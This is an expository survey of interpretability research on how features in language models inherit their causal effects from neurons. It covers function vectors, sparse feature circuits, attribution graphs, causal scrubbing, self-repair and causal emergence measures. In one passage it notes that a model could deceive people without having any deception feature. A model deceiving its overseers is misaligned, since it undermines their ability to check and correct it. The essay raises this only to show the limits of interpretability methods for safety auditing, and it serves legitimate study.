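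Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, traced function vectors further back, to the individual examples in a prompt. They blocked the last token's attention to all but one example and recorded the vector that resulted, then repeated this for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors came close to the vector for the full prompt:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

On average, the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance, and adding it to prompts without examples recovered most of the full vector's effect. The formula probably missed the remaining variance because the researchers fitted only one weight per example position for a whole batch of prompts. An attention head's output is exactly a weighted sum of what it takes from each position, but the weights differ between heads and prompts.

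How much each example contributes also depends on the other examples. If the task is to put verbs into the past tense, "put, put" is ambiguous because it also fits the task of copying a word. In prompts with ten past-tense examples, some of them ambiguous, the unambiguous ones received 32% of the relevant heads' attention when the researchers prevented the examples from exchanging information, and 61% when they allowed it. This dependence works through attention weights, which researchers can measure and change.

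Function vectors are therefore good evidence of inheritance but weaker evidence for the generalisation claim. Todd and colleagues found that a vector taken from one prompt format often worked in others, including ordinary sentences. But Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that two vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. They also identified "concept vectors", also made from attention-head outputs, which were more stable across formats. A function vector's causal effect therefore doesn't show that the model represents the task in the same way every time.

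### Sparse feature circuits

The parts of a function vector are whole attention heads. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use much smaller parts, SAE features from throughout a model. They split each component's activations into the SAE's reconstruction and an error, ε. Most uses of SAEs discard ε, but they keep it as a separate node so that the reconstruction and the error add up exactly to the model's real activations.

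A node's effect is the change in the output when the node's value is replaced with its value on a different input. Measuring this for every feature would take too many runs, so the researchers estimate it from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in the node by the slope of the output at the starting point, but this can be far off. In the made-up layer, the harsh review has f = 6, where the matched unit's slope is 1. For a change from 6 to 0, the estimate is −6, but the unit's output falls only from 2 to 0. A better method averages the slope at ten points between the two values. Three of the ten lie above the threshold of 4, so the estimate is 0.3 × −6 = −1.8. Relying on the simple estimate would produce a large discrepancy that comes from the estimation method and is unrelated to features.

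The researchers tested their circuits on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "do" and "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". They set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived on new sentences:

| Model | Feature nodes for most of the performance | Neurons for half of the performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 100 | about 1,500 |
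| Gemma-2-2B | 500 | about 50,000 |

The comparison does not show that one feature has the power of fifteen or a hundred neurons, because each feature's strength is computed from all the activations of its component, and changing it changes many neurons slightly. The comparison also favors features in two ways. First, some nodes in the feature circuits are errors, each an entire vector that may contain a great deal of information. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, performance fell severely. Second, they count every coordinate of the residual stream as a neuron, although the choice of axes there is arbitrary.

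The results support a claim about description. A short list of features predicts verb choices on sentences that the researchers didn't use to find it, and a list of neurons has to be much longer to do the same. The evaluation leaves out the first third of the network, where nodes tend to respond to specific words. The circuits that people could read in full were much less complete. For agreement across a relative clause, an 86-node circuit in Pythia and a 223-node circuit in Gemma each accounted for 21% of performance.

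The error nodes are sometimes the largest unexplained part of such an experiment, and they count against the idea that features have causal powers of their own. The network computes the error ε from its neurons, like everything else, so if the output depends on ε, the neurons do something that the listed features don't capture. If a feature had effects beyond those of its neurons, some effect would remain after accounting for every neuron.

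### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues used their circuits to correct a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and mostly did. They then applied a method called SHIFT, in which a person reads through the features in the classifier's circuit, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero. They removed 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma.

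The researchers then tested the classifiers on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
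| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The retraining used the original, one-sided data and changed only the classifier's final layer, so it couldn't have taught the classifier that gender was irrelevant.

The SHIFT result is better evidence for the generalisation claim than the node counts. People labelled the features by looking at other texts and at the words each feature promotes. Their labels correctly predicted how removing the features would affect the classifier on biographies of male nurses and female professors, which it had never seen. If the labels had carried no information about the features' effects, SHIFT should have done no better than removing random features.

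The comparison with neurons is less convincing. The researchers picked the neurons most responsible for detecting gender with the help of balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't use. But they removed only as many neurons as features, and a feature spans many neurons. Making all of SHIFT's changes directly to the neurons would produce the same classifier. A fairer test would allow changes to as many neurons as needed to match the size of SHIFT's edit. Another method, a classifier restricted to measuring how similar a text is to a list of concepts, reached 90.2% on Gemma, well above SHIFT without retraining.

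### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trace the whole path from a prompt to a single output token. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what MLP blocks compute instead of reconstructing their activations. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with these features produces a "replacement model".

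For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement, using features alone, gave the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher for easier text.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back the errors. They record the difference between each MLP block's real output and its imitation, and insert it as a fixed number. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at the values from the original run. Every activation then matches the original exactly, and the input to each feature is the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes:

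input to feature t = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + …

Here a is the activation of an earlier node, and w is the strength of its connection to t. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.

The sums balance exactly because the method adds an error term for whatever the features fail to predict, so the balance doesn't guarantee that the graph shows the model's real mechanism. Suppose an MLP block outputs 2.0 and the features predict 1.7. The method adds an error of 0.3 to make up the difference. If someone then changes an earlier feature, the real block might output 1.0 while the features predict 1.4. The error is now −0.4, but the graph still uses 0.3. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing features in the original model. They report that the results generally agree with the graphs, with some deviations.

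In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as you would expect if the paths are separate. When they reversed the features for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, but the graph doesn't explain why it gave that number.

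The addition graph also shows how the parts limit which features a layer can have. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature takes a weighted sum of its inputs and is active when that sum exceeds a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the inputs for the first two problems add up to the same total as the inputs for the other two. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't arise in one step. The researchers found intermediate features that make it possible, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

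Attribution graphs leave a good deal unexplained. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the graph uses their values without explaining where they came from. The full graphs are too large to read, so the default pruning keeps only about a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. The graphs also freeze attention, so they show what moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the first word. The experiments that change features usually freeze attention too, so they can't reveal mistakes about it. The 50% and 20% figures measure different things and can't be combined into a single unexplained share. None of these gaps suggests that features have causal powers beyond their component circuits, because the original model computes everything the graph omits with its ordinary neurons and attention heads.

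### Whether features are the right units

Tracing effects back to parts works for any set of coordinates that describes the activations completely. Suppose a network represents three shapes, each in three possible colours. A dictionary could contain six features, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. The features' contributions to the next layer can add up exactly with either dictionary. A large enough SAE might well learn the nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. So accounting for the whole effect doesn't establish that the features are the variables the network uses.

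This is a problem for what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network's computation consists entirely of directions with simple meanings that act on each other, so a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. The weaker hypothesis, that networks represent many things along directions, has plenty of support, including evidence from function vectors, but it doesn't imply the strong one.

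A network may also act on something it doesn't represent anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program that searches thousands of continuations may prefer one move because the positions after it turn out better on average. The program has a score for each move, but it may have no variable that stands for the reason. Researchers who looked for a feature representing that reason wouldn't find one, however large their dictionary. This matters for safety because a model could deceive people without having a deception feature. The steps of the search still determine the move, so the example doesn't affect the question of inheritance.

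Defenders can reply that they don't need the strong hypothesis. SHIFT worked with a few dozen features and an imperfect dictionary, and error nodes measure how much the dictionary misses. That is a good reply if the goal is to find and change particular causes, but not if it is to certify a model as safe by checking a complete list of its features.

A second objection is that the network does represent a variable, but not along separate directions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. A dictionary yielded ten features for this count, each active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of the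 variance in six dimensions. They call such a curve a feature manifold. Each of the ten features covers part of the curve, and these parts overlap.

The curve lets the model tell 41 from 42 without spacing all the counts far apart on a straight line, which would require enormous activations for the largest counts. It also lets the model compare two quantities by rotating one. Certain attention heads rotate the character count so that it lines up with a slightly larger line width, and they respond when the line is nearly full.

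Describing this with ten separate features makes the mechanism look more complicated than it is, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". It probably also creates spurious interactions between the features. Moving the count from 42 to 60 means lowering some features and raising others together, so changing only one could push the activations off the curve. When the researchers instead worked within the six dimensions, replacing the average activation for one count with that for another, the model changed its line breaks accordingly.

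The curve is a clear case of inheritance. Each first-layer attention head that helps build it writes along a nearly straight line, and only their sum is curved. As a simplified example, suppose one head's output moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) as the count goes from 0 to 40, then stays there, while another's stays at (0, 0) until the count reaches 40, then moves to (0, 1). Each path is straight, but their sum goes right and then turns upwards, so addition alone produces the bend. In the real model, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

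Gurnee and colleagues treat the dictionary features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and they needed the features to find the curve. Before looking at an attribution graph, they had tried to locate the mechanism with probes and swaps, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Later work has continued on both descriptions. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, look for the same curve in open-weight models, with code that outsiders can run. *Belief Manifolds and How to Steer Along Them* (2026) notes that Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have published a study of how SAE features tile manifolds.

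The curve is the better unit for this task because one variable, the character count, replaces ten features and their interactions. But the researchers could draw it only because they were able to count the characters in every line and average the activations at each count. For concepts that nobody knows how to measure on a scale, dictionary features may be the only practical place to start.

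## Experiments that change the parts and keep the feature

Tracing a feature's effects back to its parts shows where the effects come from, but not whether those particular parts were needed. A more direct test is to change the activations that carry the feature while keeping the feature's value the same. If those activations affect the predicted behaviour only through the feature's value, the behaviour should stay the same. The experimenter also has to check that changing the feature by a similar amount does change the output, because a feature that later layers ignore would also pass the first test.

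### Choosing what to change

For a direction w, this means adding a vector u with w·u = 0 to the activations. Here are three such edits to the made-up layer's harsh review, which has h = (3, 0, 0) and f = 6. Without an edit, the matched unit outputs 2 and the mismatched unit outputs 6.

| u | h + u | f | Matched unit | Mismatched unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | (4, 2, 2) | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 1) | 6 | 2 | 7 |
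| (0, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The first edit changes all three neurons but neither unit's output. An experimenter who made only this edit would wrongly conclude that f screens off its carriers for both units.

Random choices of u make a weak test in a large layer. If the output depends on one other direction among 4,096 dimensions, a random u typically has only about 1/64 of its length along that direction. A better test uses the gradient, which lists how quickly the output changes with each neuron. Subtracting the part of the gradient that lies along w leaves the u that changes the output fastest while f stays fixed. This leaves nothing for the matched unit and a multiple of (2, −2, 1) for the mismatched unit. Adding (2, −2, 1) to the negated compliment's (2, 4, 1) gives (4, 2, 2), which keeps f at 6 but doubles the output from 3 to 6.

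A change in the output doesn't always count against the feature, because u usually changes other features too. In the tiny network that stored five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, a given feature stays fixed only along one line. Moving one unit along that line changes two of the other features by 0.95 and the remaining two by 0.59. Similarly, changing the topic while holding sentiment fixed should change the words a model writes.

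The experimenter can choose a u that is also at right angles to the other features known to affect the output, as long as there are fewer of these features than dimensions. Alternatively, the experimenter can let those features change and predict the result with a high-level model that includes them. If the prediction is correct, the sentiment feature passes the test even though the output changed.

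In a residual stream, adding u can weaken f without changing w·h, because transformers rescale the stream before each block uses it. If u is as long as h and at right angles to it, the sum is 1.41 times as long as h, and the next block receives 71% of the feature's former value. Experimenters can avoid this by freezing the scale or by choosing a u that keeps the stream's length the same.

The next layer may also cancel u. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. They examined the strongest directions in a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, in cases where this correction occurred. The next layer tended either to remove a direction almost completely or to strengthen it by about half. Such removal is one way a network could make lower-level detail irrelevant.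 But they did not determine what the removed directions represent, so these may include useful features as well as irrelevant detail.

### Causal scrubbing

An experimenter can use the activations from another input with the same feature value instead of constructing a u. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method based on this idea, *Causal Scrubbing*, in 2022.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and must output whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two checks, and part C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the experimenter may replace A's activations with those from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. D's activations may also come from (8, 0, 4), because the combined answer is "yes" for both inputs, but B's may not, because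 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph of features, and match each feature to a part of the network.
2. Choose a reference input at random and begin at the output.
3. For each part that matters according to the hypothesis, choose a random input that gives the part's feature the same value.
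4. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, use activations from any random input.
5. Continue back through the network in the same way, choosing new inputs at each stage, and compute the output from the resulting mixture.
6. Repeat this many times and compare the average performance with that of the unedited network.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Their hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. They then added claims about how the heads get this information. On their scale, 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. The hypothesis recovered 88% with the added claims about the first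 two heads, 84% with those about the third, and 72% with both. The most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

These scores are high considering how much the experimenters replaced, which suggests that much of the variation among strings with the same feature values made little difference to the answer. The missing 28% could come from details the features don't capture or from pathways left out of the hypothesis.

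In a second experiment, a simple hypothesis about how a two-layer language model continues repeated sequences recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A revised version recovered 86%, but the revisions mainly let more information through, so the experimenters were scrubbing less. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the hypothesis allowed them to replace.

Causal scrubbing has other weaknesses. It requires feature values to match exactly, which is awkward for a feature that varies continuously. Like any method that relies on the same data, it can't distinguish two features that always occur together. It can also give a good score to a wrong hypothesis. For example, if part of the network works against the right answer, scrubbing that part improves performance, which can hide a drop in performance from scrubbing another part.

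Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method at Redwood Research, later wrote that few people had built on it. He thought one reason was that it makes explanations look bad, which he believed they are. Other researchers used it to check explanations of toy models. People still refer to it as a standard, and Barez and colleagues describe it as one of two popular ways to validate circuits, along with interchange interventions. They add that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

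*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) draws heavily on causal scrubbing but reports that its own circuits aren't fully faithful by that standard. Meeting even one of the method's two requirements was much harder than passing the test the paper used, which sets every activation outside the circuit to its average value. This matters for the generalisation claim because screening off concerns the variation that averaging removes. A circuit can pass the averaging test and still fail when the activations outside it vary as they normally do.

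### Self-repair

Experimenters can also remove part of the upstream circuit and see whether other parts produce the same result. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues did this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then measured how far the score of the model's preferred answer fell and compared that drop with the layer's direct contribution to the score.

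The score fell by much less than the contribution. At the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was strongest, the compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. The model compensated even though it had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and had been suggested as the reason models learn backups.

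The 70% figure combines two mechanisms. In the first, a later attention layer contributes more after the earlier one is removed, which resembles multiple realisation. In the second, late MLP blocks that normally reduce the score of the preferred answer reduce it less. This does not resemble multiple realisation, because nothing takes over the removed layer's job. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to a score and a later block subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A researcher who expected a fall of 1 would measure 0.7 of "repair".

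Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed individual heads on ordinary text. It was incomplete, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes overcorrected. Some of it came from the final rescaling step, because removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the number as a rough guide. They also warn that removing components may put models into states that no input could produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

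A recent study questions whether backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged statements to be true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed this signal gradually from its normal value (λ = 1), through neutral (λ = 0), to its value for the opposite kind of statement (λ = −1). They measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

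E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the signal. The contributions of 68 of 81 later units followed a line with a slope reliably different from zero. A backup that switched on only after the signal disappeared would have a flat contribution and then a jump. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68, so their support for the verdict grew as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

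On this account, removing a component releases an opposition that was already present. A straight line can describe even a unit that looks dormant. If own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, the unit contributes nothing on an ordinary run, because 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, but it contributes 0.5 when the signal is neutral. The results don't show that all self-repair works this way. The researchers chose the units because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, and the responses levelled off when the signal went well beyond its natural range.

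All these experiments measure contributions to an answer, and McGrath and colleagues explicitly leave open whether features also have a Hydra effect. To find out, an experimenter could remove part of the circuit that writes a feature and measure f further downstream. If other parts restored f and the usual behaviour followed, the feature would have persisted despite a change in its upstream circuit. If the answer recovered but f didn't, the model would have reached the answer without the feature.

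### Backup causes and broken chains

Self-repair makes it risky to test parts individually. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption. Removing Billy's rock changes nothing, so a test that removes one cause at a time will miss the backup.

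GPT-2 Small has such backups for sentences with two names. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three heads that normally copy the right name reduces the model's preference for it by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing these backups along with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

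Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect with the original three heads present, then with them removed, and looking for effects that grow. This method distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC-ROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, worse than chance. So the backups compensate for the loss of particular heads rather than for damage in general.

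Tests of single components can also miss causes that act at the same time, like the two marksmen who hit the same target, because removing either one leaves the effect in place. Mueller cautions that nobody had yet demonstrated such overdetermination in large language models, where contributions usually add up. A screening-off test should still allow for it, since changing carriers one at a time might never change the output even though changing several together would. The vector u should therefore change many neurons at once.

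A chain of causes can also fail because its last event doesn't depend on its first. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder causes the ducking, and the ducking causes the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, suppose feature A raises feature B by 1, B raises the output by 1, and A also lowers the output by 1 along another path. Changing A then has no effect on the output, even though A affects B and B affects the output.

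Mueller illustrates the consequence with Pythia-70M, a small language model, continuing lists such as "1, 2, 3". An earlier circuit for predicting the next number included a fourth-layer feature for "the next item in a series" but nothing feeding into it, because the method had kept only parts that affected the final answer. Mueller then looked for causes of the feature itself and found features for individual numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the second, and for increasing sequences in the third. People who study how a feature is realised should therefore measure its value as well as the output, or they may wrongly conclude that it has no upstream parts.

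### The same feature in separately trained networks

If a feature-level generalisation doesn't depend on particular neurons, it might hold in separately trained networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm, and they do so without first working out what it is.

They first make variants of each network. For trained models, they do this by changing components outside the known circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. They then compare the networks' activations, allowing for linear changes of coordinates, so it doesn't matter which neurons represent which information. The score is 0 if a network is always more similar to its own variant than to the other network, and 1 if this is true only half the time, which means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

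To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count the numbers and look for duplicates. They used 100 transformers for each algorithm. Scores were high when two networks shared an algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it would have been hard to tell them apart by their answers alone.

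The researchers then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences with two names. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit studies also found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Pythia models of very different sizes seem to share an algorithm, although their neurons can't correspond one to one.

This is evidence that separately trained networks can carry similar information in different neurons, but it doesn't establish that the information has the same effects. Two networks' activations could match after a linear change of coordinates even if the networks use them differently, as with the matched and mismatched units. A causal test would involve fitting the change of coordinates on some inputs, transferring a feature's value from one network to the other on new inputs, and checking whether the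 answer changed as predicted.

The experiments on true and false statements come closer to comparing effects. The important neurons were in different places in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, but accounted for between 53% and 57% of the total effect in each. Later units responded roughly linearly in all four. The similarity is striking because the models came from different companies. But it involves one task and only one or two neurons per model, so it isn't evidence about features that span hundreds of neurons.

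### One generalisation or several mechanisms

People draw opposite conclusions from multiple realisation, where a network can produce the same behaviour along many pathways. Some argue that it favours feature-level generalisations and shows a limit to mechanistic explanation, because an explanation based on particular components will fail as soon as the network uses different ones, while a description in terms of features would still hold.

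The experiments support only part of this argument. An explanation that mentions three name-copying heads but omits their eight backups will give wrong predictions when somebody removes the three. Adding the backups fixes the explanation without mentioning a feature, so multiple realisation makes the lower-level explanation longer but doesn't make it fail. The responses to removal also depend on fixed weights. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the sizes of these responses from the weights alone, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models.

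The opposite argument is that a feature with several realisations is several mechanisms under one name. Every network in the permutation experiment must compute something we could call "this list is a permutation", which leads to the answer "true". But the counting algorithms rely on the input containing only numbers from 1 to 10. If someone extended them to accept 11, a network that checked only for duplicates would classify the numbers from 1 to 9 together with 11 as a permutation, while a network that sorted the list and compared it with the numbers from 1 to 10 would reject it. Someone who knew only that both networks had a "permutation" feature could not predict this difference.

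This is a good objection to assuming that a feature name means the same thing in two networks. It is weaker against a generalisation within one network, where the later layers are the same whichever pattern carries the feature. Different upstream circuits might give f the same value, and if the later layers respond only to f, the difference between the circuits has no further effect.

So multiple realisation by itself supports neither side, but it does support a feature-level generalisation when swapping one realisation for another leaves the predicted effect unchanged. The incomplete scores in the causal scrubbing experiments suggest that in trained networks the effect stays only approximately unchanged.

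## Measures of causal emergence and synergy

Since 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relations than the finer description underneath it. He calls this causal emergence. A coarse description groups different low-level states under one value, as a feature does. Hoel accepts that the fine level fixes everything at the coarse level, so he doesn't claim that the coarse level adds effects of its own. But if he is right, a feature could be a stronger cause than the neurons that carry it, even though it inherits all its effects from them.

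### Effective information

Hoel describes a system by its possible states and the probability that each leads to each of the others. His measure of causal strength, which Hoel (2016) explains in *When the map is better than the territory*, is effective information (EI). For a system with n states:

1. Set the system to each state equally often.
2. Record the probabilities of the states that follow each one.
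3. Average these over all n starting states to get the overall distribution of effects.
4. Measure how far each state's own effects differ from the overall distribution, and average the n differences.

EI = (1/n) × the sum over all states s of KL(effects of s, overall effects)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, we divide each possible effect's probability after s by its overall probability, take the base-2 logarithm, and average these logarithms, weighted by the effects' probabilities after s. The result is how much we learn on average, in bits, about what happens next from being told which state the experimenter set.

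Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to any of those three with a probability of 1/3 each, and from state 4 it stays in state 4. If we set the system to each state equally often, each state has an overall probability of 1/4 at the next step. After state 1, 2 or 3, the distribution of next states differs from this overall distribution by log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. After state 4, the next state is certain, and the difference is log₂4, or 2 bits. Effective information (EI) is the average of these differences over the four starting states, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

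We can now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, G. G always leads to G, and state 4 always leads to state 4. If we set the system to each state half the time, EI is 1 bit. Hoel calls an increase like this causal emergence.

The increase is easier to understand if we split EI into parts:

EI = log₂n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if every state leads to a single state with certainty and 0 if every state leads to all states with equal probability. Degeneracy is 0 if the effects are spread evenly over the states and 1 if every state leads to the same state. The four-state system has a determinism of 0.41 and a degeneracy of 0. Merging three of the states into one halves log₂n, from 2 to 1, but raises determinism to 1, because the coarse description no longer specifies which of the three states comes next.

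Merging states can raise effective information (EI) even in a system without noise, if several states lead to the same next state. In an example from Aaronson's 2017 post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. EI is about 0.54 bits, because seven of the eight interventions have the same result. Merging the seven states raises it to 1 bit. Hoel gives a larger example, a network of six AND gates whose EI rises from 2.43 to 3 bits.

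### The choice of interventions

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, constructed his example to criticise the theory. Setting every state equally often means something different at each level. In the four-state system, setting G and state 4 equally often means using state 4 half the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time. Aaronson argues that a fair comparison would use the same interventions at both levels. If we do that, the gain disappears:

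| How often the experimenter sets states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information, four states | Information, two states |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Causal emergence is measured by comparing the 0.81 in the first row with the 1 in the second. When the interventions at the two levels match, the coarse level cannot carry more information than the fine level, because the fine state determines the coarse one.

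Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* that matching the interventions makes coarse causal relations depend on irrelevant detail. For example, to measure how a light switch affects a bulb, we'd have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each. He concedes that nobody has proved that effective information (EI) is the one correct measure of causal strength.

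Hoel is right about how people test light switches, but this only justifies choosing the coarse experiment. Someone who described that same experiment state by state would also get 1 bit. Hoel's later work supports this. In *Emergence as the conversion of information*, Varley and Hoel (2021) weighted states by how often the system visits them in the long run instead of equally. They state that the total information a system's past carries about its future never rises at a coarser level.

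A more important objection for features comes from Eberhardt and Lee (2022), who show in *Causal Emergence* that Hoel's theory can produce coarse variables with ambiguous interventions, meaning that the effect depends on which fine state realises the coarse one. For example, suppose state A leads to A or B with equal probability, B leads to C a fifth of the time and otherwise to A or B with equal probability, and C leads only to itself. Merging A and B raises EI from 0.73 to 0.76 bits, even though B can lead to C and A can't. The merged state doesn't screen off its realisations, so a gain in EI doesn't establish the generalisation claim.

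### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025) revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. He criticizes the original version for relying on EI, including the contested uniform interventions, and for picking out a single best level and ignoring the rest.

The new version starts from sufficiency and necessity, two properties that many measures of causation share. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect is probable when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect is improbable when other causes occur instead. Determinism and degeneracy generalise these properties to whole systems, so one version of the new score is determinism minus degeneracy, which equals EI divided by log₂n.

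Hoel then follows a path from the finest description to coarser ones and credits each level with the amount by which it raises the score. The four-state system scores 0.41. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, and adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1, so the three levels contribute 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42. Every level keeps its share in this second version, whereas in the first the best level excluded the others as causes, much like List and Menzies's downwards exclusion. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the analysis to the full hierarchy of levels and classify systems as "top-heavy" or "bottom-heavy".

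Hoel says that gains can now appear even with matching interventions, and they do in the four-state system. If we set all four states equally often at both levels, the fine description scores 0.41 and the coarse one 0.81. Both carry 0.81 bits, as the table above shows, but each score is a share of the most information its description could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The new score therefore measures how efficiently a description uses its states. This is useful when choosing a description, but it isn't a reason to credit the coarse level with additional causal power.

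The philosopher Joe Dewhurst had already made a more general version of this point about EI. In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) argues that every intervention on the coarse level is also an intervention on the fine level, so when EI rises, only our description of the system has changed. (His 2021 paper is titled *Causal emergence from effective information: Neither causal nor emergent?*) He still thinks some descriptions objectively encode a system more efficiently than others, so the coarse description isn't arbitrary. He suggests that EI may help to find what Daniel Dennett called real patterns, regularities that a complete list of the details would obscure.

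Hoel answers in the 2025 paper that predicting something from the fine level is different from identifying its cause. The positions of all the particles in a room might predict that a thermostat will read 20°C. But the temperature was necessary for that reading and the exact arrangement of particles wasn't, because many other arrangements would have given the same reading. This is a quantitative version of Yablo's argument about the pigeon. It supports citing the temperature, or the feature, as the cause. Dewhurst could accept that, since it's a claim about which description explains best. Both views are incompatible with the label claim, and neither implies that a feature has effects its carriers lack.

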